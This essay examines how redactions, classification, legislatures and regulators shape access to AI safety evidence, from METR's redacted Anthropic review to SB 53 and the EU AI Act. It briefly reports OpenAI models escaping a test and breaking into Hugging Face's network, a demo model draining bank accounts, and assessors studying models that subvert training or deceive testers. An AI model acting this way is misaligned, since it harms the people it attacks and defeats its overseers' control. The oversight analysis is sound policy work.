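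The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

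Edits to the 2002 public paper on Iraq similarly removed its hedges, but they made the danger look more certain, whereas the missing hedge here made it look more remote. Publishing that Anthropic was unsure whether it was above or below two would not have helped anyone build a better model.

Anthropic deserves some credit for the correction. It showed METR the version that contradicted its public wording and did not use its redaction rights to stop METR from pointing out the contradiction. But the correction came about three months after the report, which is a long time if the models are improving at twice their old rate.

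### Would the evidence help rivals?

Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

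The argument for secrecy is stronger here than for most trade secrets. METR was studying the danger that AI development might outrun human control, and giving every laboratory a faster method would add to that danger. If a published internal estimate showed that one kind of change to training had produced most of Anthropic's gains, competitors would know where to put their researchers, even without the details.

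The argument also has the same weakness as the mosaic argument, because almost any fact about progress might help a rival a little. Anthropic decides what to redact and gains commercially from each redaction. The redactions also fit poorly with Amodei's call to slow down, since governments that might enforce a slowdown would want to see the evidence for it. Other companies may make different choices about what to publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's November release of data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed over time. The data are probably less revealing than what Anthropic withheld, but the release shows that a company can publish some internal measures of progress.

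Anthropic could have protected its methods while telling readers more. It could have let METR publish more of its measures as rough ratios, such as "between 1.5 and 2.5 times the old rate", without the underlying quantities. It could also have set a date for releasing the rest. A pathogen protocol is likely to stay dangerous for decades, but a training method loses much of its value to rivals once they find a better one, which should happen sooner if research is speeding up.

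Anthropic's announcement three weeks earlier had led readers to expect narrow redactions. The redactions to METR's assessment do not necessarily contradict it. The assessment began two months before the announcement and may have run on broader terms, since METR described a right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic might also say that each redaction was narrow because it served one specific purpose. But limiting the purpose of redactions does not limit how much is redacted. A stronger promise would give someone other than the company the final say when an evaluator says that a redaction removes the main evidence for a conclusion.

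### OpenAI's assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The protocols also cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and discussions with employees.

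The scopes vary a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own training or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible groups, but agreed that it had not kept the promise. He noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under a White House accord on AI and did not mention Altman's promise.

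However much time they have, assessors who may look only at the tests the two sides agreed on cannot come across a bad result elsewhere, as Norway's inspectors can by searching the intelligence services' computers. Time still matters, though. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will put in about 24 months of work between them, nearly four times what METR put into its assessment of Anthropic.

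OpenAI also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This is broader than a redaction statement, which covers only what the company cut from a finished text. If OpenAI refused to show Apollo the records of a particular training run, there would be no text to redact, but Apollo could still tell the public about the refusal. METR similarly disclosed that Anthropic had dropped the check on computing power.

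### Three dismissals

An evaluator inside a company learns a lot by talking to staff, so the staff's position matters. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

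Korbak reported being told the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The two accounts are partly compatible. A company can approve of its staff talking to an evaluator and still object to how someone did it, for example if they sent confidential files without permission. The messages between the researchers and METR would probably settle much of the dispute, but they may contain the information OpenAI wants to protect. A trusted outsider could read the messages and publish a short finding on whether the researchers had gone beyond what their jobs allowed.

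Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. METR's account of Anthropic drew on about fifteen interviews, in which one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up and others described the first signs of AI doing research by itself. An employee who fears dismissal might leave out such remarks. The omission would not appear in any redaction statement, because the evaluator would never have heard them. An agreement can reduce this risk by naming staff who may answer any question an evaluator asks, and by letting the company protect its secrets when the evaluator prepares to publish.

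## What changes when the government classifies the tests?

METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence from its report. When a government agency runs the test and classifies the result, the agency decides who may read it, and anyone with a clearance who reveals it risks prison. In June 2026, the United States began building such a system for tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.

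### What the order requires

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June gave several agencies 60 days to produce a voluntary framework for developers and a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the civilian cyber defence agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) share the work. The director of the NSA decides which models count, after consulting CISA and two White House officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this leaves the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator.

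Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will also get it early. The text the White House published gives the government access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to the other trusted partners, so the government can have a powerful hacking model weeks before the companies that defend power grids and banks. News reports usually describe this period as up to 30 days before release.

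The order does not authorise any licence or approval for new models. Breaking Defense (2026), a trade publication, argued that developers still cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. The benchmarking goes ahead whether or not developers cooperate, but the order gives the NSA no way to demand an unreleased model, so a developer that did not cooperate could probably delay a test until release.

The order covers only cyber abilities, so it does not apply to tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons. It does not require anyone to publish a summary, let an outside scientist check the method or report results to Congress. The agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA measured its model badly cannot sue under it.

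### A model withdrawn within hours

The government soon showed that it could restrict a model without the voluntary framework. According to a letter from five senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the Commerce Department directed Anthropic on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The two sides negotiated in private, and the department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June.

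The department had used its powers over exports, which the June order left unchanged. The five senators accepted that it may have been responding to a real danger, but objected that nobody could predict when it would do so again. In a letter on 3 August, they asked nine questions, including whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and whether a company could see the case against it, offer technical evidence and appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. One of the five was Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose office also publicised the letter (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

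A company has a stronger claim to a gist of the secret evidence here than in most such disputes. Telling Anthropic how someone had defeated its safeguards would not have helped an attacker, and only Anthropic could fix the problem. Any delay in passing on the details would have left the model unsafe or unavailable for longer.

### A framework that companies could not copy

On the day the senators wrote, the White House said that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, and that both the benchmarks and the threshold for a covered model were secret. The order had not classified the framework itself, but a White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

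The next day officials presented the final version to companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those allowed to know the details. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), even they could not scan or photograph it, so they had to rely on memory. Other companies, researchers and allied governments had to guess at its contents.

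Some of the contents leaked. The final version had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, although in July OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' sources also said it was still unclear who would review the models or how "covered" models would be defined. One described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The NSA may have a precise threshold, but developers cannot plan around it if the agency does not share it.

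Publishing the benchmark's tasks could help attackers, and publishing the exact threshold might let a developer tune a model to score just below it. Neither risk applies to publishing the procedure, including whom a developer should contact, how long the review lasts and what the government may do with the model. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

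### Sixty pages, all withheld

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, had already requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four parts of the government on 1 September. Its reasons, given in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), were that the executive was deciding which companies could release products, and which customers could have them first, without any law from Congress.

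The government first responded within two weeks, releasing 132 pages that were nearly all blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the pages showed little except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the text of the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the system, and the terms on which companies could join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement reached that month.

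Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. The government supplied an index giving each record's date, length and subject and the grounds for withholding it, as courts usually expect in such cases. The index listed no terms for GOLD EAGLE.

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
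|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal advice |
| Draft executive order, cited for the legal authority | 7 pages | Internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 pages | National security, the same 2015 law, confidential business information |

The index, which works like a redaction statement, exposed an inconsistency. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so by claiming it the government was treating the framework as classified, although its own official had implied in August that it was not. The official may have spoken loosely, or someone may have classified the document later. Obama's 2009 order on classified information allows documents to be classified even after a request for them has arrived, but a senior official must direct this document by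 document. The government's letter warned of "grave damage to national security", which falls between the order's standards for Secret and Top Secret.

The government said it had derived the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists. That is mainly a commercial reason for secrecy, though the names could also show attackers which companies to steal a powerful model from. Early access is valuable, and without the names outsiders can't tell whether officials chose the best defenders or companies they favoured. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer for Protect Democracy, called the secrecy "fertile ground for corruption". She offered no evidence that any had occurred, and such evidence would be hard to find while the list is secret.

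The dispute has one advantage over *Reynolds*, because the Freedom of Information Act expressly lets a judge read withheld records in private. Reading the seven pages would take a few minutes. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

### Who runs the civilian testers

The government also has a civilian testing body in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It could have offered a second opinion on the NSA's work, but the June order gives it no role by name. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

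In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

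*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The centre had no permanent director. The administration had hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

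Critics feared that the White House might soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both may be right, since the centre needs the president's attention to advise him but some distance from him to act as an overseer. The story does not report that anyone has altered a finding, but the centre no longer publishes findings that outsiders could check for signs of interference.

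The arrangement also leaves fewer people inside the government who can give an independent view. Kratsios and Cairncross hold the two White House posts that the NSA director must consult about the threshold. Cairncross's office also wrote the letter refusing to release the framework. Civilian testers who thought the NSA had misjudged a model would be reporting this to people who had advised on the judgement.

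### What classification adds

Classification provides the legal channel for restricted sharing that the unclassified bird flu papers lacked. A classified test result comes with secure storage, rules on who may read it and criminal penalties for leaks. Classification adds less for material that companies submit, because the government's index cites two other exemptions that protect such material even when it is unclassified.

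The testers can also use better evidence. An NSA analyst may know which attacks foreign hackers have tried and which ones failed, and can judge how much a model would add to what they can already do. Kidder and Bethe disagreed about how much the hydrogen bomb article would add, and neither could settle it from published sources alone. The analyst can also build tasks from real attacks that no company could use. Keeping the tasks secret keeps them out of training data, so a model cannot score well by remembering the answers.

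These gains depend on the NSA doing the test well, and classification makes that harder to check. A clearance normally requires American citizenship, which rules out many of the researchers who understand the models best, including some of the company's own. A cleared engineer who reads a result may be unable to discuss it with the colleague who trained the model. The NSA could still check its work by having a second cleared team repeat a test without seeing the first team's score, or companies run an unclassified version alongside it.

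### The cryptography findings

The events of late 2026 tested how far outsiders could follow a dangerous result once the government became involved. Earlier that year, such results were public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes two attacks its researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The other attacked a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that scrambles data fewer times than the full cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

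Outside experts could check both the HAWK and AES attacks, with different amounts of effort. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it forges signatures. The AES attack is a subtler speed-up. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but a human expert still has to check that the theorem describes the cipher correctly.

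By early December the most important results were private. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they had found. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the newspaper reports that followed. According to the New York Times, the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and limit later work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The Financial Times reported that the unpublished findings, rather than the July papers, had prompted the NSA's warning about encryption that week. Rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA, a method that protects much of the internet, but neither company had broken its common 2,048-bit version.

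The two companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause. The next day VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

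The accounts may differ mainly in wording. If an agency asked for work to go through a small approved team, it could regard that as coordination, while a researcher left out of the team could experience it as a pause. Releasing the text of the request would settle this and would probably reveal nothing about the weaknesses.

The companies' assurance that there is "no immediate threat" is harder to check, and it could be true even of a serious weakness. Suppose, to use invented figures, that breaking a cipher should take 2^128 steps and the new attack needs 2^100. That is about 270 million times faster, but a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need roughly 40,000 years. Cryptographers would want to replace the cipher even though nobody could use the attack immediately. A spy agency can also store encrypted messages today and read them once it has a better attack,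 so secrets that must last for decades could still be at risk.

Only the companies and the government are publicly known to have seen the findings. The NSA can presumably confirm the mathematics. Academic cryptographers are best placed to dispute its conclusions, but many work abroad and could not get a clearance. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

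Cryptography offers a way to confirm some results without revealing them. An outside expert could create a hundred new keys, publish the public half of each and challenge the company to forge matching signatures. Success would show that the attack works without revealing how. This test is possible only if the attack is fast enough to run, either on the full scheme or on a weakened version. For slower attacks, a few independent cryptographers could read the proof under a promise of secrecy and publish a statement of how much faster the attack is than earlier ones. Naming the vulnerable scheme in that statement would show attackers where to look, but its users won't know to replace it until someone names it.

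### An agency that can use what it tests

The NSA has to weigh those drawbacks, and it has a conflict of interest. Part of its job is to read foreign communications, and a weakness in a code is most useful to it while other people still trust the code. It also protects American systems, so it should want the weakness fixed quickly. The same conflict applies to AI models, because a model that finds software flaws well enough to cross the threshold would be useful to the agency's own hackers.

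The NSA has resolved this conflict badly before. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without telling Microsoft. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and weeks later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disrupt British hospitals and companies around the world. But in December the NSA issued a warning about encryption that would make its own targets more careful, which an agency interested only in spying would have avoided. There is no public evidence that it has kept any of the companies' findings for its own use.

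The June order partly recognises the problem by placing "use" requirements, as well as confidentiality requirements, on the government's access to models. Those requirements belong in the framework, which the government will not release. Outsiders therefore cannot find out whether the NSA may break into foreign networks using a model it receives for testing, in the 30 days before the trusted partners get that model. CISA, whose mission is defence, has input into the process, but the NSA's director makes the decision.

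A government can publish rules of this kind without revealing the secrets they govern. In November 2017, after the Windows leak, the White House published the rules agencies use to decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret. The rules name the participating agencies, the factors they weigh and the way to appeal, without describing any flaw. They also make the NSA the secretariat, so the conflict of interest remains, but Congress and the public can see who is supposed to argue for telling the manufacturer.

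## Can a parliament or a regulator make a company hand over its results?

When METR published its redacted study of Anthropic in November 2026, the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for the full text. The committee was already investigating AI safety. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the inquiry's first session, on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left, and the committee then questioned those two companies, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute.

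On 27 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. Byrne asked for the full report, or the missing material in some other form, and for the basis of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

On 4 December, the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to give the committee the report or the missing information. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, explained that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

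Byrne (2026) replied within hours, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in private. He also thought White's reasoning added to the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument about confidentiality is stronger. White objected that rivals might learn from the material, but MPs do not build AI models. White also gave a single reason for all the redactions, although Byrne had asked about each one. However, Anthropic might reasonably worry that once the committee had a copy, the committee rather than the company would decide what to publish.

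The refusal is also awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. White pointed the committee to the new essay containing the proposal. Legislators cannot enforce such a limit without a way to measure speed, and the redacted material includes some of the measures METR used.

### What the Commons can do about a refusal

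The House of Commons gives its committees the power to "send for persons, papers and records", which in principle covers a private company's documents. *Memorandum from Paul Evans, former Clerk of the Journals, House of Commons* describes the power as almost unlimited in scope and largely unenforceable. Evans, who worked for select committees for 23 years, recalls that officials strongly discouraged committees from using it formally, because a failure would destroy a "carefully cultivated illusion of omnipotence". This may be why both of Byrne's letters were requests rather than orders.

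If a committee did issue an order and the company ignored it, the process would be roughly as follows:

1. The committee reports the refusal to the House, which can make an order of its own.
2. If the company still refuses, the House can ask its Privileges Committee to decide whether this is a contempt of Parliament.
3. The House votes on the finding and can admonish the offender, which amounts to a formal reprimand.

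The House once fined and imprisoned people, but it has not fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned anyone since 1880, and Evans thinks it could not simply revive those powers. *Will they come when you do call for them?*, a Hansard Society article, describes how Dominic Cummings, who had directed the campaign to leave the European Union, refused to give evidence to a committee investigating "fake news", even after the House ordered him to. The House admonished him in April 2019, and three months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

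The power works best on someone who is in Britain with the papers. In November 2018 the same committee learned that Ted Kramer, whose American software company was suing Facebook, was visiting London with internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. The committee ordered him to hand them over and sent a Commons official to his hotel. He complied, and the committee published about 250 pages the following month. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stayed abroad and declined every invitation to appear.

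The Facebook case also shows why a company might hesitate to trust a committee to keep its documents secret, although Kramer had not handed over the documents in return for a promise of secrecy. Committees can take evidence in private and choose not to publish it, and an MP who leaks it is in contempt of the House. In 1999 the House suspended the MP Ernie Ross for ten days for passing a committee's draft report to the foreign secretary. It can therefore punish an MP who leaks a company's document more severely than a company that refuses to provide one.

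The committee could summon White, who works in Britain, but distance would be a problem for an order to Anthropic because the report is in California. Travelling there would not help. According to the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, quoted in an archived Foreign Office memorandum, *Power to Sit Overseas*, a committee cannot use its power to send for papers while sitting abroad.

A formal order could still help someone who wants to cooperate. Evans knew of witnesses who had asked a committee to compel them, to protect themselves from legal liability for what they disclosed. An evaluator with a British office and a confidentiality agreement might want the same protection.

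### Giving the power some force

Other legislatures have put their powers into law. Evans lists maximum fines of about £500 in New Zealand, £15,000 for a company in Australia and €500,000 in Ireland, and several of these laws also allow imprisonment. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have statutory penalties too, so the Commons is weaker in this respect than the legislatures Westminster created. Evans found no example of anyone using these penalties, which could mean that they deter people or that they make no difference.

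In June 2022 the Commons Privileges Committee proposed a similar law. Under the proposal, described in the Committee of Privileges' *Privileges Committee publish further report on select committee powers following consultation* (2022), ignoring a summons from the Speaker without a reasonable excuse would be a crime, punishable by a fine or up to six months in prison. Having the Speaker issue the summons would protect witnesses from a committee acting on impulse. The government responded that October. The inquiry closed in May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees and Contempts*, and Parliament had not passed the law by then.

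Critics fear that such a law would draw the courts into Parliament's affairs. Evans considers this risk overstated because he found no serious conflict in the countries that have tried one. For an AI company, the small penalty is a more serious weakness, since a fine that might worry an individual would be less than a large developer pays its lawyers to review the summons.

### What Britain's own testers can pass on

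Companies give the AI Security Institute access to their models voluntarily, so MPs may not be able to rely on it to learn about dangerous models. In early September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get access to new models from either company.

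The government has also been guarded about the institute's work. When an MP asked in January which companies had let the institute test their newest models before release, a minister replied that the government gave no "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September Byrne complained that the committee's request to meet the institute had not been confirmed after almost two months. The institute gave evidence in October.

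Nine days before writing to Anthropic, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of any legal power to obtain access to models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. It describes the leading developers as beyond the UK's jurisdiction because they have their headquarters in the United States and China. Parliament's power to summon does not reach them, but a law can apply to any company that sells its models in Britain, and the European Union has taken this approach in its own market. A company could respond by keeping its best models out of Britain, which is a bigger risk for a country of 70 million people than for the EU.

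### Subpoenas and demonstrations in Washington

The US Congress is much better placed to get documents from American AI companies. Its committees can issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or produce records, and anyone who wilfully ignores one commits a crime punishable by up to a year in jail. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, served four months in 2024 for ignoring a subpoena about the attack on the Capitol. Congress depends on the Justice Department to prosecute, so a company that the president favours may escape prosecution.

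The Senate can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena. In 2015 a subcommittee investigating sex trafficking demanded records from the advertising website Backpage, whose chief executive refused. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to go to court, and a judge ordered compliance that August. The documents showed that Backpage had been deleting words from advertisements that suggested the person for sale was a child. The case took about a year, which is quick for litigation, but an AI company could release several new models in that time.

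Congressional committees do not have to accept trade secrecy as a reason for withholding documents, though they often agree to read sensitive ones in private. They could subpoena METR as well as Anthropic, and a confidentiality agreement between the two would not be a defence. The committee's chair or majority usually decides whether to issue a subpoena, so the minority party can rarely obtain documents that the majority does not want to see.

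Companies also voluntarily give lawmakers private demonstrations. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, attended one by Anthropic in 2026. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026), which draws on Punchbowl News, quotes his account. He said Anthropic told its Mythos model to find a security flaw at a bank and drain the accounts, and the model succeeded. Another model, which the article does not identify, took 30 seconds to produce a plan for kidnapping a lawmaker. Garbarino said that about 95% of his colleagues did not understand what was going on.

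In July, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive planned to brief lawmakers and the administration on the company's next models. An OpenAI executive who was campaigning for a national AI standard said the meetings would partly cover how the models would affect work.

A demonstration can teach a politician more in ten minutes than a long report, but it is weak evidence about risk. The company picks the task and the model. The audience sees one success and does not learn how many attempts failed, whether the bank's defences were realistic, or whether the safeguards on the public version would have stopped the attack. Lawmakers could fix much of this by bringing a technical adviser, choosing some of the tasks themselves, and asking how often the model succeeds. They would still see only what the company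 agreed to show, so a subpoena for the test records would help.

### What California receives

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish safety documents and send the state two kinds of private report.

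The first is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models. Such an assessment could cover the risks METR studied, such as a model acting without permission inside the company. The company sends these summaries to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, though it may set another reasonable schedule.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These include a theft of model weights that leads to injury or death. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

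The state must limit access to officials with a specific need to know, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office or the Attorney General may, but need not, pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and public safety. This power does not cover the quarterly summaries. From 2027 the legislature will get an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

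Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an official who reads a private summary could compare it with what the company has told the public, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. But the company writes the summary, and the law gives the emergency office no express power to demand the tests behind it. The company must, however, explain any redactions and keep the original text for five years, and the Attorney General could presumably seek that text in an investigation. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

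### New York's amended law

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and it would have let state officials see a company's safety plan with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments replaced most of the text with language close to California's.

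Some differences remain. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the Attorney General enforces the law. It takes effect in January 2027.

The new office may matter more than the lost provisions, because the department's staff are used to reading confidential company records and asking for more. But the state gave up a useful rule that companies keep replicable records of their tests. A company with such records can give them to a checker if a dispute arises, without having to publish them.

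### What the EU can demand

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based, and puts extra duties on those that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing such a demand. For example, a company with $40 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

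The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta refused. Its safety chapter requires a company to send the AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers by the time the model goes on sale, or slightly later in some cases. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and describes its tests. For each relevant evaluation, it includes at least five examples of the model's inputs and outputs, chosen at random so that the company can't pick flattering ones. The AI Office can ask for more examples.

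The company may redact this report only where national security law requires it, so it cannot withhold something from the AI Office as a commercial secret. An American company could, for example, have to leave out a test result that the National Security Agency had classified. The company may keep commercial secrets from the public, which gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

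The Code provides weaker access to reports by outside evaluators. Companies are expected to attach them only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, so a company that had agreed with its evaluator to keep a report private might send a redacted version. The AI Office could then use its formal power to demand the rest.

The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that such duties alert regulators to dangers they could not otherwise learn about, but that this one depends on how the Act defines a serious incident. The definition is based on results, such as death, damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A dangerous behaviour that engineers catch before it causes harm may therefore go unreported, although it is often the most useful warning. The Code partly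 fills the gap by covering serious security breaches, including theft of model weights.

Officials must protect trade secrets and source code, and may ask only for what they strictly need. Under the Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model and prompt it to demand information, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. Developers can appeal fines in the EU's courts. Members of the European Parliament have no automatic right to read the reports.

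### The White House Accord

The US government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

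The companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Without an accepted standard, an auditor must judge for itself what is good enough, which is easier to do honestly if the client cannot dismiss it. The company chooses the auditor, and it is not yet clear who will read the findings. No law obliges a company to keep its promise, but the government has ways to punish one that does not, as shown by the order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June.

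The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require Congress's own auditors to report every year on whether the AI audit industry remains independent of the companies it checks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the website LessWrong. The bill would also create a public register of the largest developers.

### Where METR's missing pages could go

| Arrangement | Who can see more than the public | What they see | Who can challenge it |
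|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | MPs and their advisers, if the company agrees | Whatever the company provides | The House, by admonishing the company |
| Congressional subpoena | Committee members and staff | The documents they demand | Congress and the company, in court |
| California's SB 53 | Emergency officials and the Attorney General | Companies' risk summaries and incident reports | The Attorney General |
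| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The new oversight office | Similar reports, with faster notice of incidents | The Attorney General |
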